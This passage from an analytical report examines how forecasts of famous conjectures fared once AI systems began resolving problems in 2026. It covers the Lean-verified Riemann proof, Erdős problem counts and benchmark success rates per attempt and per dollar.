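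Sempere promised checks after three, five and ten years. The first was due in November 2025, but he had posted no result on his site by August 2026 or in the forum thread by October. A partial count of well-known results on Wikipedia's list gives at least two for those three years. In 2023 David Smith and colleagues found a single tile that covers the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and in 2024 Jineon Baek posted a proof of how large a sofa can be and still turn a right-angled corner in a corridor. The count is too incomplete to show whether the total reached six.

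The five-year check of Laplace's rule, due in November 2027, will mostly measure a change in the rate at which conjectures are resolved. The Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were all resolved in 2026. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on open problems on a single day that October. If the count of resolved conjectures goes above 24, Laplace's rule will have failed because the rate changed, and the check won't show how well the rule would have done at the old rate.

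In the same discussion, Sempere could find no conjecture in the earlier AI Impacts study's data that had been proved between 2014 and 2020, and called this odd. Either unusually few of the listed conjectures were resolved in those six years, or the 2020 update missed some resolutions, in which case the study's half-life of 117 years is too long.

### Forecasts about AI and famous conjectures

Some forecasters tried to predict the change in method itself. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer roughly 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, many of them by giving a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how many theorems an AI system would be the first to prove.

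Carlini (2025) reported that most respondents were sceptical and many thought zero was a likely answer, which Carlini then considered "probably right". One respondent wrote that language models were good at predicting what people already know but not at novel reasoning. By the end of 2026, any range that stopped at zero had proved wrong. Carlini counted only systems that work without human input. This may exclude the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Levent Alpöge guided the model, but AI systems had also settled many less famous questions.

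Before any outcome was known, Carlini found that the survey's respondents were overconfident. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. If respondents had judged their uncertainty well, about 90% of the ranges would have contained the answer. This overconfidence appeared throughout the survey, both among those who expected a great deal from AI and among those who expected very little.

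Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, has asked when the Millennium problems will be solved. In 2020 a member, isinlor, posted *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and by November 2025 the page also listed median dates from related questions. The table adds an October 2025 forecast from Metaculus (2021) and later forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis that *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Häggström and Mowshowitz, 2026) recorded.

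| Event | Forecast as it stood in | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next Millennium problem solved | November 2025 | September 2031 | September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes conjecture proved false | October 2025 | 2081 | September 2026 (Clay's version) |
| Riemann hypothesis settled | November 2025 | December 2059 | November 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis settled | July 2026 | 2040s | November 2026 |
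| Riemann hypothesis settled | November 2026, days before the proof | 2035 | November 2026 |
| P versus NP settled | November 2025 | September 2072 | Still open |

Some of these medians come from very few forecasters, 12 for Navier–Stokes and 21 for the 2059 date. Mowshowitz also warns that many members do not keep their forecasts up to date, so in November 2026 their true expectation for the Riemann hypothesis was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026. Forecasters repeatedly moved the date earlier, but never by enough. The night before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson said that one could no longer be sure of such things, but did not name a date.

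The yes-or-no forecasts were less far off:

- Metaculus members gave a 38% chance in November 2025 that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. A question already closed to new forecasts, Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, stood at 58%.
- On Manifold, where people bet play money, the price of *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* implied a 31% chance in July 2025. The easier question *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* stood at 71%.
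- In December 2025, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, also on Manifold, implied only a 13% chance of this happening before 2027.
- The median member of a panel of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported this in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

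All six events had happened by the end of November 2026, judging by the mathematics rather than by each site's rules on publication. The six forecasts had an average Brier score (the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect) of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

That score is unfair to the forecasters for two reasons. The six questions depend on the same few results, so they amount to little more than one test. Also, a question about what will happen by 2030 or 2040 has an answer in 2026 only if the event has already happened, so scoring such questions early selects the cases in which caution was a mistake.

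Forecasters were better at predicting whether a conjecture would be proved or disproved than when. Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* put the chance of a proof at 92%, assuming a resolution by 2100. Being confident about the answer did little to help them predict when it would come. In Gasarch's polls, the share of respondents who thought that P and NP are different rose from 61% to 88%, while respondents' predicted dates for a resolution stayed spread over centuries.

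After the Riemann proof, the price on a real-money market for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50%. With 13 months left, those prices implied hazard rates of about 5% and more than 60% a year. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. The outcome will be one of the first tests of whether forecasters who were too slow to expect change now expect too much of it.

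### Order, date or method

The largest errors, measured by the ratio of the predicted wait to the actual wait, came from changes in method. The ratio is a better measure than the difference in years because a ten-year error matters more for a problem resolved next year than for one that stays open for a century.

| Forecast | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
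| Sipser in the mid-1970s, P versus NP | About 25 | Over 50 | Too early by a factor of at least 2 |
| Hilbert in 1919, Riemann hypothesis | At most 24, Hilbert's remaining life | 107 | Too early by a factor of at least 4 |
| Metaculus in November 2025, next Millennium problem | 5.8 | 0.8 | Too late by a factor of 7 |
| Metaculus in November 2025, Riemann hypothesis | 34 | 1 | Too late by a factor of 34 |
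| Metaculus in October 2025, Navier–Stokes | About 55 | 0.9 | Too late by a factor of 60 |

Before AI, most failed forecasts about famous problems predicted a solution too early, as New Scientist's did for P versus NP. Hilbert's remark about 2^√2 was an exception, proving far too pessimistic because of a new method. The record is slightly biased toward optimistic failures, because they show up as soon as the forecast date passes, whereas a pessimistic forecast can't fail until someone solves the problem.

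Errors in the predicted order of resolution are harder to judge. In November 2025 Metaculus members expected Yang–Mills to be resolved in 2052, before the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved first. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* records that an AI system has since constructed a Yang–Mills theory, which leaves open the question of its lightest particle's mass. P versus NP, which Metaculus members placed last, is also open. With so few resolutions, this is hardly better evidence than Hilbert's three problems.

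Some forecasters had considered AI. In the 2018 poll, Ryan Krusinga expected AI to settle P versus NP sooner than people thought, and Bogdan Grechuk predicted that within 20 years mathematicians would press a button and either see a proof or give up. Gasarch doubted that a computer would solve the problem. The 38% forecast also included a solution by AI as a serious possibility. Forecasters' bigger mistake was in judging how soon a new method would work and on how many famous problems.

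A median date can also fail to show how likely a forecaster thinks such a change is. Suppose that in October 2025 someone gave a 20% chance that AI had raised the hazard rate for the Navier–Stokes problem to 50% a year, and otherwise assumed 1%. Their median date would have been about 2072, with a 25% chance of a resolution by the start of 2033. The corresponding Metaculus dates were 2081 and February 2034. Yet this forecaster would have given the problem a 9% chance of being resolved within a year, nine times what the 1% rate alone implies.

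## What happened to old conjectures once AI worked on them

AI changed how conjectures are resolved sooner than forecasters expected. Between May and November 2026, AI systems resolved or helped to resolve five well-known conjectures with a combined age of 408 years.

| Conjecture | What it says | Posed | Outcome in 2026 | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n | 1946 | Refuted in May | 80 |
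| Jacobian | A polynomial map that passes a certain test on its derivatives can be undone by another polynomial map | 1939 | Refuted in July, for three or more variables | 87 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | The logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time | 1999 | Refuted in October | 27 |
| Riemann | The non-trivial zeros of a function that describes the primes all lie on one line | 1859 | Proved in November | 167 |
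| VP ≠ VNP | The permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications | 1979 | Proved in November | 47 |

The five conjectures are on the list only because they were resolved, so their ages can't be used to estimate a hazard rate. Three of the five turned out to be false, which surprised the field in at least one case. Mathematicians generally believed Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant area that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians improved the result within weeks. Four of them then used related techniques to refute the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products. The whole-number version is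 still open.

Two companies reached the last of these results almost together. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic dates its model's core idea for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released a refutation. On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Both companies' models probably became good enough for these problems at about the same time, since two groups would be unlikely to find the same solutions within days of each other if solutions arrived rarely and at random. Rivalry probably brought the release dates closer together, but it doesn't explain why both companies had solutions to release.

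### The Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge released the 20 November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code without an accompanying paper. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof but needed only about a day for this one.

The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof on 21 November. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things they had established:

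- The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
- Every step is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

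A formal proof that assumes set theory shows that two of the checkers never accept an invalid argument. The checkers also worked from a plain export of the proof they were checking, so malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not have affected the checks.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check would have exposed a trick like the one Trail of Bits used, which left an extra axiom behind. One independent checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. Lean's own kernel was still checking the export when Sutherland last updated his log that evening.

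None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument. Referees of an ordinary paper accept a proof by following it, so by the time the field agrees that a theorem is true, at least a few people can explain why. With Lean, a computer can confirm each step without anyone understanding the overall plan, so a theorem can be accepted before anyone can explain why it is true. Alpöge admitted to presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. A written-out version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to post it.

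The explanation has therefore come after the conjecture was resolved. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Alpöge expects others to simplify that proof a great deal. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false within days of the first.

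The practice had begun by September, when the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow. Tristan Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Waiting times that end with such a time-stamp are precise to the day, but they measure how long it took to learn whether a statement is true. Measuring how long it takes to understand why would require a later end date, which nobody can yet give for the Riemann hypothesis.

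AI has also helped people find errors in false proofs sooner. Kempe's false proof of the four colour theorem stood for eleven years. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes a more recent draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. Ravi Vakil posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and within hours readers using several AI models had reported problems.

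### The 717 open-problem records

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, by Jin, Ke and Sui, helps show how widely AI is closing old problems, which famous successes alone do not. It covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. Authors disclosed using AI in 3,575 of them. In 1,712 of those, the AI had contributed to the mathematics itself, for example by constructing part of a proof or checking one formally. Those 1,712 papers yielded 717 records of named open problems.

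| Status | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved, conjecture true | 329 | 46% |
| Resolved, conjecture false | 181 | 25% |
| Partially resolved | 93 | 13% |
| Still open | 103 | 14% |
| Unclear | 11 | 2% |

An AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned these labels. It read each paper, or only the beginning and end of the 1,007 longest, and answered a fixed questionnaire. It had to support its answers about AI use with word-for-word quotations. It did not judge the mathematics, so if the authors wrote that they had proved a conjecture, it recorded the conjecture as "resolved true". Jin, Ke and Sui have more than ten volunteers checking a sample by hand, but that work was unfinished when they published.

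The 510 resolved records make up 71% of the total, but this is not a success rate, because people rarely write papers about attempts that made no progress.

Only 329 records give the year the problem was posed. (The number resolved as true is also 329, by coincidence.) Of these records, 68 date from before 1990, another 24 from the 1990s, and 36 from 2026 itself. So people are using AI on new problems as well as old ones.

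Jin, Ke and Sui also list the 50 oldest problems with a known year that the model labelled resolved, which date from 1913 to 1989. At least four of these entries are not separate new resolutions. Trygve Nagell proved the first entry, the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, in the 1940s, and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem is also decades old. Both records probably come from papers that formalized known proofs in Lean. Borsuk's problem is listed as refuted, but the first counterexample dates from 1993. The sum-product conjecture appears twice. Excluding these four entries leaves at most 46 separate new resolutions of problems posed before 1990, in under six months.

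Of the 50 records, 17 come from papers posted between March and June and 33 from papers posted in July and the first 20 days of August, so the daily rate of old resolutions rose by a factor of nearly five. The daily number of papers in which AI contributed to the mathematics rose about as fast. There were 610 such papers in the first period and 1,102 in the second, so the number of old resolutions per hundred papers barely changed, from 2.8 to 3.0. These rates were calculated for this report.

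The increase therefore came from more mathematicians using AI, or disclosing that they had, while the yield per paper hardly changed. This suggests that the number of old problems resolved in a given month depends heavily on the number of attempts. The models may still have been improving, and a better model may have attracted the extra users. Twenty of the 50 records, all from July or August, name a version of GPT-5.6.

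### The Erdős problems as a running count

Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each as open or solved. The October 2026 figures below come from Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*. The August 2026 count of open problems also appears in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*.

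| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Open | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 | 38% |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | 46% |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | 47% |

Over the year the number of solved problems rose by 156, but the number of open ones fell by only 40, because Bloom added 116 problems. Between 40 and 156 problems went from open to solved, depending on how many of the 116 were still open when Bloom added them. Scientific American cites a page started by Terence Tao that narrows this range. According to the page, AI tools had helped to move about 100 Erdős problems into the solved column since October 2025.

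About 665 problems were open on average, so 100 to 156 changes a year is a rate of 15% to 23%. This is far above the 1% estimated for famous conjectures, but the site's rate was already high before AI solved any of its problems. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, when the list was shorter, 111 problems changed from open to solved, or 67 a year. Even if 600 had been open throughout, that would be 11% a year. AI seems to have raised the yearly number of changes by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3.

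Most of those changes also involved no new mathematics. Mehtaab Sawhney, who was trying ChatGPT to check the literature, found that it could point to an existing solution of an Erdős problem marked as open. Sawhney and Mark Sellke then used it to find overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Ordinary searches miss such papers because the papers may never mention Erdős or may use another field's vocabulary. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that the model can match the underlying idea when the words differ.

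A solution to an already solved problem is easy to mistake for a new result. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted what he and Liam Price believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Their next solution, to problem 728 in January 2026, held up, and nobody has found an earlier proof.

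A forgotten solution should be dated to when it was first found. Problem 333 was resolved in 1977, so a survival curve should end its wait there, and the solution's rediscovery in 2025 adds nothing to that year's hazard rate. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had searched 700 problems the site listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. If the same proportion of the whole year's changes were new solutions, there would be only 31 to 48 of them, a rate of 5% to 7% a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the models improved after January and the old papers that were easiest to find had already turned up.

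*Erdős problems in the AI era* warns that its dates record when the database was updated, which may be well after a proof, and that they do not show which AI model, if any, helped.

### Forgotten problems

Bloom has said that many of the early AI solutions were to problems people had forgotten. When he launched the site, he wondered whether modern techniques "could clear up many of these more obscure problems" and leave a core of hard ones.

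Waiting times therefore partly measure neglect. A problem posed in passing in 1981 and then ignored has been open for 45 years, but people may have spent only a few weeks working on it. Attention alone can restart progress. In November 2025, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, made progress without AI on problem 1102, which Erdős had posed 44 years earlier. The difference was that the problem now had a web page, where Tao and others commented.

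As an invented example, suppose a month of expert work has a 20% chance of solving any one of 100 obscure problems, and each problem gets one such month in its first 50 years. Twenty are solved, which looks like a hazard rate of 0.45% a year. If someone then spends the equivalent of a month on each of the other 80, and the chance is still 20%, another 16 are solved at once. The yearly rate rises sharply, although the problems are no easier and the methods may be no better. A language model can quickly try hundreds of minor problems one after another, which nobody had the time to do before 2025.

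People can also neglect one side of a famous question. Many had worked on the unit distance problem, but most believed the conjecture, so they probably put less effort into finding a counterexample than the problem's fame would suggest. That may partly explain why refutations are so common in the 2026 record, making up 35% of the resolved records in Jin, Ke and Sui's data.

The Riemann hypothesis was among the most heavily studied problems in mathematics, and hundreds of published results assumed it, so neglect does not explain how long it stayed open. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was younger, but researchers had relied on it just as routinely.

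Obscure problems can also take longer to resolve because nobody has settled exactly what the problem is. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Jiang, Liang and colleagues point out in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) that a formal translation can compile, and even be provable, while changing the problem's meaning. A machine-checked proof therefore gives less assurance for these problems.

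### One higher rate, or several?

A constant hazard rate since 2000 already fits the Millennium problems badly, but it is less clear what should replace it. AI may have raised the rate for every kind of problem, raised it only for some kinds, or cleared a backlog that can be cleared only once. Each possibility would produce a different pattern of resolutions.

If the rate of resolution had risen equally for all problems, those resolved in 2026 should be about as old as those still open. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 12,151 problem records, nearly all of them open or of unassessed status, with a known year of origin for 3,389. Of these dated problems, 2.7% are from before 1950 and 7.7% are from the 1970s. Jin, Ke and Sui's list of the oldest resolved problems has seven from before 1950 and 15 from the 1970s. If 71% of their dated records were resolved, as in their full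 set, those are 3.0% and 6.4% of the dated resolved problems.

The two age profiles are similar. Once AI is working on problems, a problem's age seems to have little bearing on its chance of being resolved. The constant-hazard model predicts this within a period, even if the rate has jumped between periods. But the evidence is thin because there are only seven problems, one of them is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, and authors are more likely to give a date for a problem that is old enough to be interesting.

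The record is less even across fields. AI contributed to the mathematics in 13% of papers in metric geometry and 12% in combinatorics, but only 2% in partial differential equations. At least 28 of the 50 oldest resolved problems are labelled combinatorics or number theory, which are the main fields of 15% of all the papers. This comparison overstates the gap, because a paper can have several labels but the 15% counts only main fields. Language models have had more success in these two areas than in most others, and Bloom's website collects hundreds of suitable problems.

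That concentration may reflect which problems people have tried the models on more than what the models can do. The famous resolutions of 2026 extend to algebra, fluid dynamics and the theory of computation. Those came from companies' strongest systems or from an expert working closely with one, whereas most of the papers in the survey came from people using ordinary products. An obscure problem in a less popular field may have to wait until someone thinks of trying it.

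If AI were clearing a one-off backlog, solutions would come in a burst and then decline, and the Erdős count roughly fits this pattern. The solved total rose by 145 in the roughly ten months to August 2026, or 14 or 15 a month. It rose by only 11 in the next two months or so, even though new models had appeared. But two months is a short time, and the October count may not yet reflect the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. People may also have lost interest. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore", and Tao has stepped away from the site's community.

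If experts abandon a type of problem once AI starts solving it, the ones it cannot solve may stay open longer than they would have before. Forecasters therefore cannot simply add the human and AI hazard rates.

A backlog cannot account for everything. It does not explain the famous cases, which had never lacked attention, or the 36 records of problems posed in 2026. Nor can AI take credit for the whole increase. Yao and colleagues compiled 110 problems resolved between January and September 2026 and looked at what the solvers disclosed:

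| Role of AI | January–June | July–September | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI produced the key mathematics | 14 | 41 | 5.9 times |
| AI assisted a human solution | 14 | 22 | 3.1 times |
| No AI use disclosed | 6 | 13 | 4.3 times |

Solutions with no disclosed AI use also became more than four times as frequent, and a sudden jump in human mathematicians' productivity in July does not explain that. Some solvers may have used AI without mentioning it, and Yao and colleagues probably found recent solutions more easily than earlier ones. Whatever caused the increase presumably inflated the other two rows as well, so the sixfold rise in the first row overstates AI's contribution.

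Most plausibly, the hazard rate has risen for problems of every age, especially where people can easily try a model on many problems, and part of the rise on lists like Bloom's comes from clearing a backlog. The rate may therefore not settle at a new constant level. Suppose each major new model can resolve 5% of the problems still open when it appears, four such models arrive each year, and all other work resolves 1% a year. About 19% of open problems would be resolved in a year, mostly in bursts after each release. If new models then stopped resolving problems that their predecessors could not, the rate would drop back to 1%, and a forecast based on the average over the busy years would be too high by a factor of nearly 20.

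## Tests in which every attempt is counted

Nobody can work out a success rate from the AI results of 2026 alone, because people announce the conjectures that AI systems resolve but rarely mention the failures. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains of this bias and lists other facts that announcements often omit: the number of attempts, the computing power used, the help that people gave, and how much of the solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom add that people rarely try different models on the same problems, so it is hard to tell when AI first became able to solve a given one.

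In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had failed on other major problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many. Ten successes would be a 50% success rate if the company tried 20 problems, but 0.5% if it tried 2,000.

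In 2025 Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions by evolving computer programs, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Improving on a known solution usually does not resolve a conjecture.

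When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, it said it had set the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of complete solutions among the 372 at 63%, which lowers the rate to about 6%. They also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. That rate is hard to compare with the October one without knowing how difficult each set of problems was and how much the company spent on it.

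### Sixty-eight Erdős conjectures

For their benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, published in September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems before running any model. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 Erdős problems then open on his website, looking for the most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Two of the problems include more than one conjecture, so the benchmark has 68 conjectures in total.

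Each model had one attempt at each conjecture and had to write a proof or a refutation in Lean. It could use a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access or human help. The attempt ended when the model succeeded, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A separate program then checked that the submission proved exactly the right statement from Lean's standard axioms.

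A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 2.9%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concludes that AI breakthroughs on problems of this kind are "real but still fairly uncommon". The scores predate the proofs of October and November 2026, so the strongest systems at the end of the year would probably do better.

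Two successes give a 95% interval of 0.4% to 10%. That interval is too narrow because a single insight might settle all seven of the conjectures about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums.

The score also depends on the budget allowed for each problem. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. At the true prices, the failed attempts had cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that had truly cost at most $300, which excluded a refutation that had cost $405. With a budget of $550, the same run would have scored three out of 68, or 4.4%. Jiang and colleagues recommend publishing the resources used, the model's settings and any human intervention alongside a success rate, because the rate alone can hide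 such differences.

Requiring Lean probably lowers the scores. A model may find a correct argument and then use up its budget formalizing it, especially if the argument relies on theorems missing from Lean's library. The proof that refuted the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI.

### Trying the same conjecture again

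Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with the same version of GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various settings. These brought the number of conjectures resolved to five. The table includes every completed attempt on those five, with simplified descriptions.

| Erdős problem | What the conjecture says | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n positive whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed multiple of 2ⁿ | Refuted | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
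| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours even if each finite part is very close to needing only two | Refuted | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from n whole numbers have many more than log n different prime factors between them | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every branching pattern of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
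| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent for the most links a network can have while avoiding some two-colourable pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five conjectures. It made between two and five attempts at each of another 56 conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. The remaining seven conjectures had only one completed attempt each.

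No single success rate fits both groups. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 14 successes would have been scattered over about 13 different conjectures. The chance of their falling on five or fewer is below one in ten million. (This calculation and the next are new.)

But comparing 14 out of 20 with 0 out of 172 exaggerates the contrast, because it sorts the conjectures by their results. Any conjecture with at least one success goes into the first group, so the second cannot have any. Adamczewski and Bloom may also have run the model again on some conjectures because it had already solved them.

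A fairer comparison groups the conjectures by whether the model resolved them in the original benchmark run, then counts only later attempts. The model resolved problems 1, 74 and 126 in that run, though one of these results, a refutation that cost $405, did not count towards the score. It succeeded again in nine of 11 later attempts on those three (82%), but in only two of 120 later attempts on the conjectures it had failed to resolve (1.7%).

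This is direct evidence that the problems differ in difficulty. A model can start each attempt afresh, but mathematicians remember what they tried before, so waiting times alone cannot provide this evidence.

The later attempts were not systematic. Budgets and settings varied, the number of attempts differed between conjectures, and technical failures ended some attempts early, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Larger budgets are still unlikely to explain the gap, because the model resolved problem 74 for as little as $47 but failed on most of the others at more than ten times that cost.

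Whether an attempt succeeds also depends partly on luck. GPT-6 Astra spent at least $545 on problem 548 in the original run without solving it, but another attempt succeeded for $363. A conjecture with a one-in-three chance of being solved per attempt would still be open after three attempts about 30% of the time. The same model may therefore be able to solve a few of the 56.

### Easier lists and harder lists

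Other tests have used very different sets of problems. The Google DeepMind team that searched 700 Erdős problems found new solutions to only four, or 0.6%. The rate is 1.9% if the nine solutions it found in the literature are included.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe another test, in which George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public Lean collection. The system resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. Many of the statements were parts or variants of a problem. The nine belong to seven problems, and the system unambiguously resolved only four of those.

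That 2.5% is close to GPT-6 Astra's 2.9%, although Bloom's list was chosen to be hard and the other list included whatever people had formalized. A newer model on a harder list can score about the same as an older system on an easier one, so a success rate is meaningful only when both the solver and the list are specified.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, has 50 problems whose solution is an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. A problem is impossible if no such object exists, which Epoch AI estimates is true of 10–40% of them. Even a perfect solver would therefore score only 60–90%, however many attempts it made. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this limit by accepting refutations as well as proofs, though a conjecture that can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms would be impossible to resolve.

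The First Proof project uses problems that are certain to have a solution. Mathematicians contribute ten at a time from their own research, after solving them but before posting the solutions anywhere. For the second set, the organisers themselves ran four AI systems, using models available in late May 2026. Expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable solution from at least one system.

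First Proof (2026) reported the results of its third round on 14 October. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, a program that calls the same model many times and checks its work, solved nine. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

| Test | Problems attempted | Resolved | Success rate |
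|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's search | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 4 new, 9 already in the literature | 0.6% new, 1.9% in all |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal statements of Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 difficult Erdős conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 open problems | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9%, or 6% in full |
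| First Proof, third round, GPT-6 Astra | 10 problems with unpublished solutions | 7 | 70% |

GPT-6 Astra appears twice in the table, with success rates of 2.9% and 70%. First Proof did not require Lean, which explains some of the difference, but most of it is probably due to the difficulty of the problems. The problems in First Proof's third round all had known solutions of at most 12 pages, whereas mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of Bloom's.

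### From attempts and dollars to years

Counting attempts instead of years avoids the distortion from neglected problems, because an attempt with a fixed budget is a known amount of work. If each attempt on a conjecture independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This is the constant-hazard model with attempts in place of years.

The 2.9% success rate does not give a reliable half-life for Bloom's list, because it is an average over conjectures that may differ in difficulty. If every conjecture had a 2.9% chance of being resolved on each attempt, about 23 attempts on each would resolve half the list. Run at the same time, they would take at most 72 hours, for a half-life of about three days. But if GPT-6 Astra could always solve two of the conjectures and never the other 66, it would have scored the same 2.9% in the original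 run, and another 22 attempts on each would have added nothing. The later attempts suggest that its actual chances fall between these two cases.

Money spent is a finer measure of effort than the number of attempts, because it shows how far each attempt went. An attempt that stops at $300 without a proof is a censored observation, like a conjecture that is still open, so the methods for censored waiting times also work for budgets.

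The cost per success has to include the cost of failed attempts. The average result in the October release used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. If OpenAI spent as much on each of the 4,000 problems, the cost per result was about 11 times higher. It would be even higher if failed attempts took longer than successful ones, as they did in FrontierMath Erdős.

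| Test | Total spending | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
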